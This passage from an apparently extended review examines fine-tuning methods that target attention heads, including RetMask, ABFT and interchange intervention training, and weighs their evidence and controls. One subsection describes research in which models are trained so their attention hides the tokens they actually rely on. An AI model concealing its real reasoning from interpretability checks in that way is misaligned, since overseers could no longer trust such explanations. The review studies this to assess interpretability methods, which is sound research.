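Ma and Okazaki ran the test on texts of 20 lengths, up to 5,000 tokens, with the needle at 10 different depths. In Llama, they counted every head with a score of at least 0.1 as a retrieval head, which gave 40 of the model's 1,024. They lowered the threshold to 0.05 for Qwen3-8B and the Instruct and Think versions of Olmo-3-7B, which gave 79 heads in Qwen3-8B.

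### Training against the masked copy

In RetMask, the researchers first disable the retrieval heads in a copy of the model by zeroing the part of the output matrix through which those heads write to the residual stream. They then give both models the same prompts, about 294,000 in Llama's case, taken from a collection of real chatbot conversations. They train the intact model with ordinary DPO, using its own original answers as the chosen responses and the copy's answers as the rejected ones. The loss has no term for the heads or their attention, and training can also update weights outside the heads.

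In one rejected answer, the copy was asked to introduce a company called Chengdu Push Biotechnology, but it called the company "Chengdu" and got its street address wrong. In others, it ignored a required format or contradicted its own reasoning. The prompts averaged only 64 tokens, so the copy was losing details from a few lines back.

Although the loss never mentions the heads, it does push on them, as the first training step shows. At that point the model and its frozen reference are identical, so the step for one pair is proportional to $\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)$. If the chosen answers are plain samples from the model, the first term averages to zero, because a model's probabilities always sum to 1. With $\pi'$ for the masked copy, what remains on average is

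$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi'}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = \nabla\, \text{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi).$$

The first training steps therefore move the model away from its copy. We can treat the output of the 40 heads as multiplied by a factor that is 1 in the intact model and 0 in the copy. Lowering this factor makes the model more like the copy, so a step away from the copy will tend to raise it above 1.

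But the same step also updates every other weight, so the model can also move away from the copy by changing the layers that use these heads' output, or by learning to avoid the copy's typical mistakes. The argument applies to any heads, so training against a copy that lacks 40 random heads should tend to strengthen those 40.

### Results on long texts

Ma and Okazaki tested the models on HELMET, a benchmark with seven kinds of long-text task and inputs of 8K to 128K tokens. Their four controls kept DPO and the prompts but took the rejected answers from other sources. One used answers from a smaller model, and another used the same model's own answers that a judge model had rated lower. The other two used answers from copies with the same number of heads masked, chosen at random from either the non-retrieval heads or all heads. The table gives the average scores at the greatest length tested.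 Ma and Okazaki ran only two of the controls on Olmo-3, which accepts at most 64K tokens.

| Source of rejected answers | Llama-3.1, 128K | Qwen3, 128K | Olmo-3 Instruct, 64K | Olmo-3 Think, 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.40 | 44.73 | 25.00 | 35.07 |
| Smaller model | 47.53 | 45.51 | 22.02 | 33.92 |
| Lower-rated own answers | 46.05 | 44.49 | – | – |
| Non-retrieval heads masked | 47.19 | 45.48 | 23.18 | 34.34 |
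| Random heads masked | 47.04 | 45.86 | – | – |
| Retrieval heads masked (RetMask) | 48.68 | 45.62 | 25.59 | 35.54 |

RetMask raised Llama's score by 2.28 points. Masking non-retrieval heads instead raised it by 0.79, and using a smaller model's answers raised it by 1.13, so between half and two-thirds of the gain seems to depend on masking retrieval heads in particular. RetMask also scored highest at every shorter length except 32K, where it tied with the smaller-model control.

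RetMask's 1.49-point lead over the non-retrieval control in Llama is unlikely to be due to chance, even though each figure comes from a single training run. When the researchers repeated the Llama experiment with prompts from a different collection of conversations, WildChat, RetMask again led that control by 1.49 points (48.83 to 47.34).

The Qwen3 results are weaker. Random masking scored slightly higher than RetMask at 128K (45.86 to 45.62), although at the four shorter lengths it left the model 1.6 to 4.1 points worse than no training. The 45.86 is doubtful because the paper's breakdown by task gives the average for the same condition as 45.37, and the seven task scores beside it average 44.89. The other averages in that breakdown match their task scores. RetMask would be ahead if either lower figure were correct.

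Ma and Okazaki also gave RetMask a small advantage over the controls. They trained each model with both thresholds, 0.05 and 0.1, and kept the one that scored higher on HELMET itself, using a cheaper scoring method. Llama improved by at least a point with either threshold, so the choice hardly affects the conclusion for that model. But with the rejected threshold, Qwen3 gained only 0.16 points at 128K and Olmo-3 Think lost 0.49 at 64K.

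The tasks show more clearly what RetMask added in Llama. These are the scores at 128K:

| Task | No training | Non-retrieval heads masked | RetMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding planted facts | 95.13 | 96.69 | 95.44 |
| Answering from retrieved passages | 58.58 | 59.00 | 59.71 |
| Answering with citations | 3.09 | 3.45 | 5.25 |
| Ranking passages by relevance | 13.73 | 11.38 | 18.16 |
| Learning from many examples | 83.80 | 84.28 | 84.92 |
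| Questions about long documents | 42.69 | 40.93 | 43.84 |
| Summarising | 27.81 | 34.62 | 33.45 |

RetMask's largest gain was in summarising, but the control gained even more there. Ranking passages accounts for about two-thirds of RetMask's lead over the control. Citation scores rose by 70% in relative terms, but they started very low and stayed low. Scores barely changed on finding planted facts, the task most like the test used to identify the heads. Llama was already close to the maximum on that task, which left little room for improvement, but the benefit still came from tasks other than the one that defines a retrieval head.

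The controls mask as many non-retrieval heads as RetMask masks retrieval heads, but this usually does far less damage. Without its 40 retrieval heads, Llama also gets noticeably worse at mathematics, and with more than 60 masked, its score on a set of competition problems collapses. Masking non-retrieval heads leaves the chosen and rejected answers more alike, so DPO has less to learn from. A fairer control would mask enough other heads to do equal damage. The smaller-model control partly answers this objection, because a much weaker model's answers helped Llama only half as much as the masked copy's did.

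Two further experiments suggest that much of what the models learn comes from the text of the answers. Qwen3 trained on pairs from Llama and its masked copy improved at 8K to 64K by about as much as it did with its own pairs (0.7 to 1.5 points, against 0.8 to 1.5), although Llama's heads have no particular counterparts in Qwen3. Its own pairs were clearly better only at 128K, where it gained 0.72 points with them and 0.09 with Llama's. SFT on the chosen answers alone lowered Llama's score at 128K from 46.40 to 37.34. In theory, imitating its own samples should on average leave a model unchanged, so the fall probably reflects a side effect of the training, such as overfitting to short conversations. Still, it shows that the chosen answers alone cannot account for the gain.

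### Did the masked heads change?

After RetMask, the average retrieval score of Llama's heads was 0.020, up from 0.017. Scores rose by an average of 0.051 for the 40 masked heads and 0.001 for the other 984. The masked heads, 4% of the total, therefore account for about two-thirds of the rise (40 × 0.051 = 2.04, compared with 984 × 0.001 = 0.98 for the rest). Their share could be anywhere from 58% to 81%, because the 0.001 is rounded and the actual figure could be between 0.0005 and 0.0015. Ma and Okazaki conclude that RetMask "selectively strengthens the retrieval heads targeted during training."

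Using the same needle test to select the heads and measure the change biases the comparison against the reported result, rather than toward it. Heads selected for high scores in a noisy test will include some that scored high by chance, and those should score lower when tested again. Selection noise alone would therefore have lowered the masked heads' scores and raised the others'.

A more serious problem is that the masked heads had the highest scores to begin with. Suppose they accounted for two-thirds of the model's total retrieval score before training, or about 0.29 each. If every head's score then rose by 17.6%, the masked heads would gain 0.051 each, which matches the observed gain. Ma and Okazaki plot the starting scores but do not give the masked heads' average or compare the proportional rise in masked and unmasked heads, so the rise may be concentrated in the masked heads only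 because their scores started higher.

An even rise in scores across all heads could come from a change in the model's answers. A needle token counts toward a head's score only if the model writes it. If Llama used to reproduce six tokens of a ten-token needle and now reproduces seven, a head that always attends to the right place goes from 0.6 to 0.7 without any change in its attention. RetMask could well have this effect, because many rejected answers contain miscopied names and addresses, and training against them should make a model copy more accurately. To rule this out, an experimenter could make both models produce the same correct answer and compare where their heads attend.

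The most important missing results are retrieval scores for the control models, which were trained against a smaller model or against copies with other heads masked. The appendices don't include them. If the scores of those models' retrieval heads also rose by about 0.05, the rise would be an effect of this kind of DPO in general. If they didn't, and the heads masked in the control copies grew stronger instead, that would be very good evidence that the training strengthens the specific heads it targets.

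Ma and Okazaki also do not ablate anything in the trained model, so they do not show that the gain on HELMET depends on the changed heads. Ablation alone would not be enough, because Llama already needed these heads before training. Copying only the 40 heads' trained weights into the original model, as Gupta and colleagues did with the heads that follow a wrong hint, would show how much of the gain those weights account for. This needs testing because the retrieval scores come from copying in texts of up to 5,000 tokens, while the HELMET gains are mostly in ranking passages in texts of up to 128,000.

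### Concentrated and scattered retrieval

RetMask helped some models much more than others, which Ma and Okazaki attribute to how concentrated retrieval is in a few heads. In Llama, a small group of heads has most of the high retrieval scores, so masking it ruins many answers and gives DPO a strong contrast. In Qwen3 and Olmo-3 Instruct, retrieval is spread across more heads, and the remaining heads can compensate for the masked ones. The self-repair seen in ablation experiments makes such compensation plausible.

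The evidence is thin, though. The paper plots the distribution of scores for each model but calculates no measure of concentration, and the plot for Olmo-3 Think can't be compared with the others because that model reasons before it answers the needle question. The ranking of the remaining three models by gain depends on the length of the text. At 8K, the gains were 2.11 points for Llama, 1.78 for Olmo-3 Instruct and 0.57 for Qwen3. At 64K, they were 1.50 for Llama, 0.59 for Olmo-3 Instruct and 1.35 for Qwen3.

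The explanation also fitted a result that turned out to be wrong. The acknowledgements mention an implementation error in the Olmo experiments, and correcting it showed that RetMask worked on all four models. One appendix, apparently older, still reports "limited effectiveness" on Olmo-3 and attributes it to how the model organises retrieval. An explanation that fits both the faulty and the corrected results needs a sharper test, such as predicting the gain for several new models from a single number calculated before training.

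### The earlier supervised version

A year before RetMask, *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) used masked retrieval heads to produce bad examples for supervised fine-tuning. The goal was faithfulness, meaning that every sentence of a long answer has support in the documents supplied with the question. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, masking the top 100 retrieval heads cut the faithfulness score from 80.1 to 35.9, while masking 100 other heads cut it only to 77.1. The masked model made much the same kinds of errors as the unmasked model, mostly mixing supported statements with invented ones.

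Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-2 on both good and bad answers. The good ones came from a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and the bad ones from Llama-2 with its retrieval heads masked. Each answer followed a marker that labelled it faithful or unfaithful, so the model learned to produce either kind on demand. When it answers a real question, the method computes the next token's logit after each marker, $\ell^+$ and $\ell^-$, and combines them as

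$$(1+\alpha)\,\ell^+ - \alpha\,\ell^-, \qquad \alpha = 0.2.$$

The method favours words that the model would be less likely to write in its unfaithful mode. For example, a token with a logit of 3 after the faithful marker and 1 after the unfaithful one gets a final logit of 3.4, while a token with a logit of 3 after both stays at 3.

| Training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers only | 73.0 | 74.4 |
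| Good and bad answers, with markers | 80.0 | 80.4 |
| The same, with the combined logits | 82.4 | 83.8 |

These are average faithfulness scores over five sets of questions. Most of the gain came from adding the bad answers. Some of it may come from answers that contain less information, because on one set the 7B model's answers covered 42% of the points in the reference answers, compared with 48% when it was trained on good answers alone.

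After the unfaithful marker, the model has to behave as though its retrieval heads were missing. It could do so by suppressing them, in which case their retrieval scores should differ sharply between the two markers. It could equally learn what unfaithful answers sound like and leave the heads unchanged. Huang and colleagues don't report head scores after training. They found that the masked model's answers worked better as bad examples than answers containing swapped names, altered relations or deliberate inventions, but they didn't train a model on answers from a copy with other heads masked. Their experiment supports masking as a way to produce realistic mistakes for training data more than it supports a claim about the heads.

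### The same recipe for images

In *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (August 2026), Park, Choi and colleagues applied RetMask's recipe to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. They first looked for heads that find the object a phrase refers to. The model was asked to write the coordinates of a box around the object, and they scored each head by how much it attended to the part of the image inside the correct box as the model wrote them. Masking the 20 highest-scoring heads out of 784 cut Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on one standard test from 86.2% to 7.5%. The model still wrote well-formed coordinates, but for the wrong place. Masking 20 random heads left accuracy at 86.1%.

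The researchers trained on 6,000 examples, using the intact model's box as the chosen answer and the masked model's box as the rejected one. DPO on these pairs raised accuracy by an average of 0.78 percentage points across three tests. The control, with 20 random heads masked, improved less, though its result appears only in a chart.

This is a modest replication of the benefit. The control is easy to beat because masking 20 random heads hardly affects the model's accuracy, so most of the rejected boxes would have been about as good as the chosen ones. The RetMask controls have the same weakness to a lesser degree. The researchers also drew a new random set of heads for every example, so the control pairs did not consistently reflect the loss of any particular heads. Park and colleagues suggest that DPO makes the model rely more on the masked heads, but they did not measure the heads after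 training.

Their results also show that when separate teams trained the same language model to handle images in different ways, the resulting models used nearly the same heads. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, both built on Qwen2.5-7B but with different vision components and training, share 15 of the top 20 heads on the published lists, compared with about 0.5 expected by chance. A second pair, built on Qwen3-8B, shares 18 of 20. In a third pair, built on Llama-3, masking the heads found in one model cut the other's accuracy from 85.8% to 5.8%. Most likely, the language model already had heads suited to looking things up, and training on images recruited them.

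### Retrieval heads after ordinary long-text training

Retrieval scores also vary with training that doesn't target any heads, so the missing control scores are especially important for RetMask. In *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to handle 32,000 tokens instead of 8,000. They used either real examples or synthetic ones, which ranged from documents written by a language model to lists of meaningless codes. They counted every head with a score above zero as a retrieval head.

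On questions that require three linked facts, Llama trained on real data scored 0.45 (F1, a measure of overlap with the right answer) and had 129 retrieval heads. Trained on the best synthetic data, it scored 0.41 and had 112 heads, about 85 of which were among the 129. Trained on the meaningless codes, it scored 0.32 and had 100 heads. Across the synthetic datasets for this task, models that used more of the real-data heads tended to score higher (rank correlation 0.75). The correlation was 1.00 for a task of citing the right documents, but only 0.22 for simple questions about one passage. In Mistral, the correlations for the same three tasks were 0.40, 0.82 and 0.16. Each correlation is based on at most eight datasets.

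Zhao and colleagues describe retrieval heads as "learned" from each dataset, but the counts may partly reflect the test material. They measured each model on held-out text of the kind it was trained on, such as codes or real documents. Heads that look absent from the model trained on codes might have scored above zero on real text. The same problem affected the counts of new heads after reasoning training.

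Their patching experiment avoids this problem because both models read the same real questions. The researchers took the outputs of some heads from the model trained on real data and put them into a model trained on synthetic data. They patched either heads that both models used for retrieval or heads that only the model trained on real data used for it. For the Llama trained on codes, patching 71 shared heads raised the score on single-passage questions from 0.48 to 0.73. Patching the same number of unshared heads lowered it to 0.43, and patching random heads raised it only to 0.50. So the synthetic data seem to have trained heads that the real task needs, but less well than the real data did.

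The pattern has clear exceptions. With one synthetic dataset, patching in random heads raised the score from 0.41 to 0.70, while patching in shared heads raised it only to 0.51. In Mistral, patching shared heads into the model trained on codes cut its score from 0.15 to 0.02. As with Goat and Llama in the entity-tracking study, a head's patched output also includes any improvement in the layers before it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that synthetic training may change what reaches the heads. If so, the problem arises before the heads, and training could improve retrieval scores without changing the heads' own weights.

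### Which heads do the retrieving?

RetMask depends on finding the right heads. In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual score misses many of them because it counts only literal copying, whereas a model often has to find a relevant passage and then rephrase it or reason about it. They instead measured how much each head attends from the words of the question to the passages that answer it, using 70 real questions about long conversations.

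In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, RetMask's main model, only 8 of the top 32 heads by this measure were also among the top 32 by the copying score. Removing the heads chosen by this measure made the model fail the needle test almost completely, while removing those chosen by the copying score did much less damage, even though they had been selected using the needle test. The scoring method seems to matter more than the material it is applied to. When Zhang and colleagues applied their score to needle tests instead of real questions, the resulting heads ranked passages almost as well, scoring 46.8 on a standard test, compared with 47.5 for the heads chosen using real questions and 43.4 for the copying heads.

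The two scores may pick out different steps of one process, with some heads finding the passage and others copying from it. If so, the copying heads' scores could rise because the searching heads direct them better. This possibility is especially relevant to RetMask because its clearest advantage is in ranking passages, which takes a lot of searching and very little copying. The heads may also differ from task to task. Zhao and colleagues found that, in Llama, retrieval scores on two question-answering tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with each other, but only 0.15 and 0.28 with scores for finding the evidence for a citation.

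When Park and colleagues compared the two approaches on images, however, measuring attention from the answer generally identified the more important heads. In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing the top 10 heads by attention from the answer cut accuracy from 91% to 33%, while removing the top 10 by attention from the question left it at 80%. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B with five heads removed, choosing them by attention from the question lowered accuracy more.

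Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, object to any fixed list of retrieval heads. They recorded which heads were retrieving at each token as Llama-3.1-8B copied out a needle. On average 13 were active at a time, but 238 of the 1,024 were active at least once, and the set changed considerably from one token to the next. Masking the heads active at each step destroyed performance on the needle test, while masking an equal number from the top of a fixed list did far less damage. The comparison gives the changing set an advantage, because masking it removes exactly the heads attending to the word the model is about to write.

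The overlap figures in the same study support fixed lists more than Lin and colleagues suggest. The active heads had an average Jaccard index of 0.35 with the fixed top 20 and 0.12 with the fixed top 100. They take this as evidence that even a long list misses most of the active heads, but 13 active heads compared with a list of 100 cannot score above 0.13, even if all 13 are on the list. An index of 0.12 means that about 95% of the active heads were on the longer list. By the same arithmetic, the top 20 contained roughly two-thirds of them. RetMask's 40 heads therefore probably include most of the heads that copy at any given moment, although many of the 40 will be idle then.

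Rescoring the existing RetMask models with the question-based measure would help separate copying from searching. If the searching heads became stronger and the copying heads only responded to that change, RetMask changed retrieval through heads that were mostly not on its list.

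## Induction heads: training on attention patterns instead of answers

RetMask targets its chosen heads indirectly, through pairs of answers. In *Mechanistic Fine-tuning for In-context Learning*, Cho, Luo and colleagues (2025) target heads directly with Attention Behavior Fine-Tuning (ABFT), whose loss depends only on where certain heads attend, not on the model's answer. Accuracy still rose, so the rest of the model must have used the changed attention.

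### How a model classifies from examples

A prompt might contain four film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then a fifth review with no label. Language models can often supply the missing label without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. ABFT builds on the account of in-context learning in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024). In that account, the model first gathers the content of each review at the token just before its label, such as a colon. Some heads then copy that content into the label token, so a token like "negative" also carries a summary of its review. At the end of the prompt, induction heads attend to the labels whose reviews resemble the new one and copy those labels into the answer. These heads match by meaning, whereas Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by how they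 handle exact repetition.

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained small two-layer transformers to label an image from two labelled examples. They measured how well a head does the last step by subtracting its attention to the wrong label from its attention to the right one. Heads with a larger difference did better when all the other heads in their layer were disabled. The strongest head reached 98% accuracy alone, and the other heads together reached the same accuracy without it. ABFT trains large language models on nearly the same difference in attention.

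### The loss

For each prompt, ABFT sums each head's attention from the last token to the $k$ label tokens. It selects the head if the total exceeds $k/(k + \log n)$, where $n$ is the prompt's length in tokens. With four examples and 100 tokens, the threshold is about 0.46. ABFT repeats the selection for every prompt, so there is no fixed list of heads.

Let $\alpha_i$ be a selected head's attention to label token $i$, $I^+$ the label tokens that match the correct answer and $I^-$ the others. The head's loss is

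$$\mathcal{L} = A\sum_{i \in I^-} \alpha_i + B\sum_{i \in I^+} (1 - \alpha_i).$$

The constants $A$ and $B$ start at 0.5 and 1. Suppose the new review is positive, and a head puts 0.15 and 0.10 of its attention on the two "positive" tokens and 0.30 and 0.20 on the two "negative" ones. The total is 0.75, so the head is selected, and its loss is 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.85 + 0.90 = 2.0. If training moves the attention to 0.40 and 0.30 on the "positive" tokens and 0.05 on each "negative" one, the loss falls to 0.05 + 0.60 + 0.70 = 1.35. The loss cannot fall below 1 here because a head's attention sums to 1.

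The penalty on wrong labels tends to spread attention out, so fewer heads pass the threshold, while the reward for right labels does the opposite. Cho and colleagues therefore adjust $A$ during training with a feedback controller that keeps the number of selected heads steady.

Training updates the query and key matrices of every head in every layer and leaves the value, output and feed-forward weights frozen. Any change in the answers must therefore come from a change in where at least one head attends. That head may not be one of the selected heads, because the gradient also reaches the layers below them. The loss does not use the model's answer, but it does use the correct answer to determine which label tokens to reward.

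### Accuracy, cost and controls

Cho and colleagues trained nine models, from GPT-2 Large to a 56-billion-parameter Llama-3, on 512 prompts from each of eight datasets. The tasks included judging sentiment, sorting questions by type and detecting hate speech. Average accuracy rose in all nine models, by 2 to 18 percentage points. In Llama-3-8B it rose from 66.6% to 80.2%, mostly because the model improved on tasks it had done badly. Its accuracy at telling subjective from objective sentences rose from 62.3% to 92.7%, but on film reviews it fell from 92.9% to 92.5%.

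The paper emphasises that ABFT beat MetaICL, an earlier method that trains on answers, with about 7,000 times less data (63.2% against 53.8% in GPT-2 Large). That comparison favours ABFT, which trained on the dataset it was tested on, while MetaICL trained on a broad mixture. It is fairer to compare ABFT with end-to-end training (ordinary training on the answers) on the same dataset. For this comparison, the researchers compressed the models to four bits per weight and used LoRA.

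| Model | Before training | Same dataset, ABFT | Same dataset, end-to-end | Other datasets, ABFT | Other datasets, end-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 8B | 66.0% | 72.5% | 78.3% | 64.3% | 61.7% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 14B | 72.6% | 78.2% | 78.3% | 67.2% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 75.3% | 79.6% | 82.1% | 65.0% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3, 56B | 71.0% | 79.5% | 82.8% | 67.3% | 64.9% |

End-to-end training took 2.2 to 2.7 times as long as ABFT and usually gave better results on the trained task. Both methods made the models worse on other datasets, but ABFT did less damage. In three of the models, this could be because ABFT had taught them less. The 14B model is more informative because both methods taught it equally well, yet it lost 5.4 points on other datasets with ABFT and 9.0 with end-to-end training.

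Cho and colleagues also conclude that the training has to be confined to induction heads, because accuracy fell when they applied the loss to all heads. But that run also had the feedback controller switched off, since the controller has nothing to control without the selection step. The right comparison is with a run that kept the selection and held $A$ fixed. Compared with that run, selecting heads raised accuracy by 9.7 points in Llama-3-8B and 1.3 in Falcon3-7B, and made no difference in the 14B Qwen model. No run applied the loss to an equal number of other heads.

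Another test suggests that ABFT does more than improve the copying of labels. The researchers gave the trained Llama-3-8B prompts in which none of the four examples had the right label. The heads almost stopped attending to the labels, as the penalty had trained them to do, yet the model still did better than with no examples. The examples must have helped in some other way, which the paper does not identify.

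### What training on answers does to attention

Ordinary training on answers may already include ABFT's objective. Suppose there are two labels, and each unit of a head's attention to a label token adds $c$ logits to that label. If the head gives $m^+$ of its attention to right labels and $m^-$ to wrong ones, it adds $c(m^+ - m^-)$ to the right label's lead over the wrong one. Training on answers widens that lead, so when $c$ is positive it pushes $m^+$ up and $m^-$ down. With $A = B$, the ABFT loss is a constant minus $A(m^+ - m^-)$, which pushes the same way. However, the gradient from the answer is larger for heads with a large $c$ and fades once the model is confident and correct, whereas ABFT pushes every selected head on every prompt, regardless of how much that head contributes to the answer.

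Cho and colleagues looked for this overlap experimentally in GPT-2 XL. Starting from the original weights $\theta_0$, they trained one copy end-to-end ($\theta_E$) and another with ABFT ($\theta_A$), then mixed the two changes in varying amounts:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + a_E(\theta_E - \theta_0) + a_A(\theta_A - \theta_0).$$

Accuracy did not collapse anywhere between the two trained models. The same was true in GPT-2 Large when the MetaICL model replaced $\theta_E$. The researchers infer that the training objectives are essentially consistent. This is weak evidence, because models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights often stay connected in this way, and the researchers did not compare them with a third model trained for an unrelated purpose. The attention maps are more direct evidence. After end-to-end training, heads also concentrated on the correct labels, though the paper shows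 this for only a few prompts.

If the finding holds more generally, a loss on the answers and a loss on the attention patterns change the same part of the mechanism. "Changing outputs" and "changing mechanisms" would then be poor names for the two kinds of training, because they only describe what the loss was applied to. In either case, researchers have to measure separately what changed inside the model. The overlap is probably partial, since end-to-end training reached clearly higher accuracy in three of the four models.

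### Are these the right heads?

Function-vector heads are an alternative to induction heads as the explanation of in-context learning. To find them, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, shuffled the labels in a prompt so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced each head's output, one head at a time, with its average output from intact prompts, and picked the heads that did most to restore the right answer. The sum of these heads' average outputs is a single vector that acts as an instruction for the task. Adding it to the residual stream of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, raised accuracy on tasks such as giving antonyms from 39% to 91% with shuffled examples, and from 5.5% to 57.5% with no examples.

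Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters. Heads that score high on one measure tend to score fairly high on the other, so the researchers ablated the top heads of one kind while sparing any in the top 2% of the other. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced it substantially. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) also found that function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads in three models, although the two built by adding or repeating layers relied more on induction heads than the ordinary one did.

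This is a smaller problem for ABFT than it sounds, because the two papers define "induction head" differently. Yin and Steinhardt scored heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, while ABFT selects any head that attends mostly to the labels. Todd and colleagues observed that function-vector heads mainly attend to the example answers, so ABFT may well be training many of those heads too. Cho and colleagues don't report how much the two groups overlap.

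*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) shows that the definition of an induction head matters. Gao and Gao studied three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, using made-up labels such as "foo" and "bar". In Qwen3-4B, about ninety "reader" heads attend from the end of the prompt to the labels of sentences in the same class as the new one, which is the behaviour ABFT rewards. When the researchers patched in the outputs of twenty readers from a prompt with the class changed, they reproduced about 60% of the resulting change in the answer. But in Llama-3.2-3B, the heads that a standard induction score picks out kept the readers' attention on the first token, and removing them increased the model's preference for the right label.

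Gao and Gao also found two dozen "brake" heads in Qwen that suppress the most recent label. Removing them nearly tripled the correct label's lead. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports similar opposition among heads that are sensitive to the example labels. This is a problem for ABFT because its loss does not depend on what a head writes. If a brake head attends mostly to labels, it passes the threshold, and training then rewards it for attending to the label it suppresses.

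In a later paper, *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) separated knowing which labels are possible from choosing the right one. Removing the top 3% of induction heads from Llama-3-8B mostly made it answer with words that were not labels. Removing a different set of heads, which attend mainly to the new text, cut accuracy by about 30%, but most answers were still valid labels. Induction heads therefore seem to help more with identifying the possible labels than with choosing among them. The experiment may understate their role in choosing, though, because an answer that isn't a valid label is wrong whichever label the model would have chosen.

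If the heads that ABFT selects also started out listing the possible labels, then training changed what they compute instead of only strengthening it, because their attention now separates the right label from the wrong one. Repeating the ablations on an ABFT-trained model would show whether this happened.

### Attention that moves while the information stays put

There is an older reason to distrust any result about attention weights. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to hide what they relied on. They chose tokens that a task required, such as the pronouns in a biography when the task was to identify the person's gender, and added a penalty to the ordinary loss:

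$$-\lambda \log(1 - a),$$

where $a$ is the total attention to those tokens and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In a recurrent network, attention to the pronouns fell from 97% to practically nothing, while accuracy stayed at 100%. Without the pronouns in the text, the same kind of network reached only 63%, so the trained one was evidently still using them.

Pruthi and colleagues traced how models still used the pronouns after training had reduced attention to them. When they set the remaining attention to zero, one network still got over 99% right, because the information had already moved into neighbouring tokens before the attention step. A simpler model, which couldn't pass information between tokens, made the pronouns' vectors much longer so that a tiny attention weight still carried a strong signal. Zeroing the attention cut that model's accuracy to about 50%. BERT, an early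 transformer, could also learn to pay little attention to the pronouns without losing accuracy.

Pruthi and colleagues rewarded right answers and penalised the attention that normally produces them, which gave the models an incentive to produce those answers another way. ABFT avoids this incentive because it does not train on the answers, and it freezes the value weights, so training cannot simply rescale what the heads copy. If the change in attention had not affected anything downstream, accuracy would have stayed the same.

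It remains unclear how much of the gain came from the selected heads' attention. Training could have altered earlier heads so that the model represents the new text better. The selected heads would then attend to the right labels, but the answer would also improve through other heads. Resetting only the selected heads' attention, as in the worked example of a single head, would show how much it contributed, but Cho and colleagues did not run that test.

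### Training a component to have a specified effect

A stricter method, interchange intervention training, builds such a test into the loss (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021, *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*). The researcher writes a simple program for the task and assigns one of its variables to a set of neurons. Training then swaps those neurons' values between two inputs and rewards the network for matching the program's answer when the variable is swapped in the same way.

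Their smallest example is a network that should answer "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. It has two hidden units,

$$h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2,$$

and answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1. It gets all four possible inputs right. The goal is for $h_1$ to stand for the first input and $h_2$ for the second.

In one training step, the network first runs on a source input, (1, 0), which gives $h_1 = 0.45$. It then runs on a base input, (0, 1), which gives $h_2 = 0.5$, and the saved 0.45 replaces the base run's $h_1$. The sum is 0.95, which is below the threshold, so the network answers "false". In the program, taking the first variable from the source and the second from the base gives 1 and 1, so the answer should be "true". The gradient of this error flows back through both runs. The update raises $h_1$ to about 0.50 and $h_2$ to about 0.55, and lowers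 the threshold to about 0.95. Before the step, 26 of the 32 possible swaps agreed with the program, and afterwards all 32 do. The network's answers to the four ordinary inputs never changed.

The same gap between answers and mechanism appeared in a full-sized model. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. They compared it with a program that first works out how the two verb phrases are related. In one version, they used the program only to label extra training examples. That model answered perfectly but agreed with the program on few of the swaps. With interchange training on a middle or late layer, the model came close to 100% on both the answers and the swaps. The first model may have computed the relation between the phrases somewhere other than the chosen neurons, so its low agreement doesn't prove that it lacked that step. Still,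 the two models show that similarly accurate models can work differently inside, and that training can determine which one results.

Interchange training also prevents the workaround that Pruthi and colleagues found. If information about the variable still reached the output by another path, that path would carry the base input's value, and the swap would give the wrong answer on some pairs. When the loss is zero on all pairs, the network provably follows the program with respect to that variable. In practice, training only brings the loss near zero on a sample of pairs, and sometimes it doesn't achieve even that. With interchange training alone, a network got 0.26% of the action sequences right on a navigation task with directions absent from training.

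The method requires a program for the model to imitate, which is one reason its uses have stayed fairly specialised, such as predicting glucose levels in diabetes (*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, 2025). Labelling from examples is simple enough to write as such a program. One could take two prompts with the same examples but new sentences from different classes, swap the selected heads' outputs at the last token, and train the model to give the other prompt's label. This would train the heads to control the answer, whereas ABFT only requires them to attend to the right place.

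## Mathematics: updating only the components that matter

Attention Behavior Fine-Tuning applies its loss to selected heads but updates the query and key weights of every head. In *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025) took a stricter approach to mathematical word problems and froze everything except the selected components. Their method builds on the conclusion of the entity-tracking study, also led by Prakash, that fine-tuning mostly strengthens circuits a model already has. If so, training only the right circuit should be enough. Accuracy rose, but it rose about as much when the researchers trained every component.

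### Finding the token where a solution goes wrong

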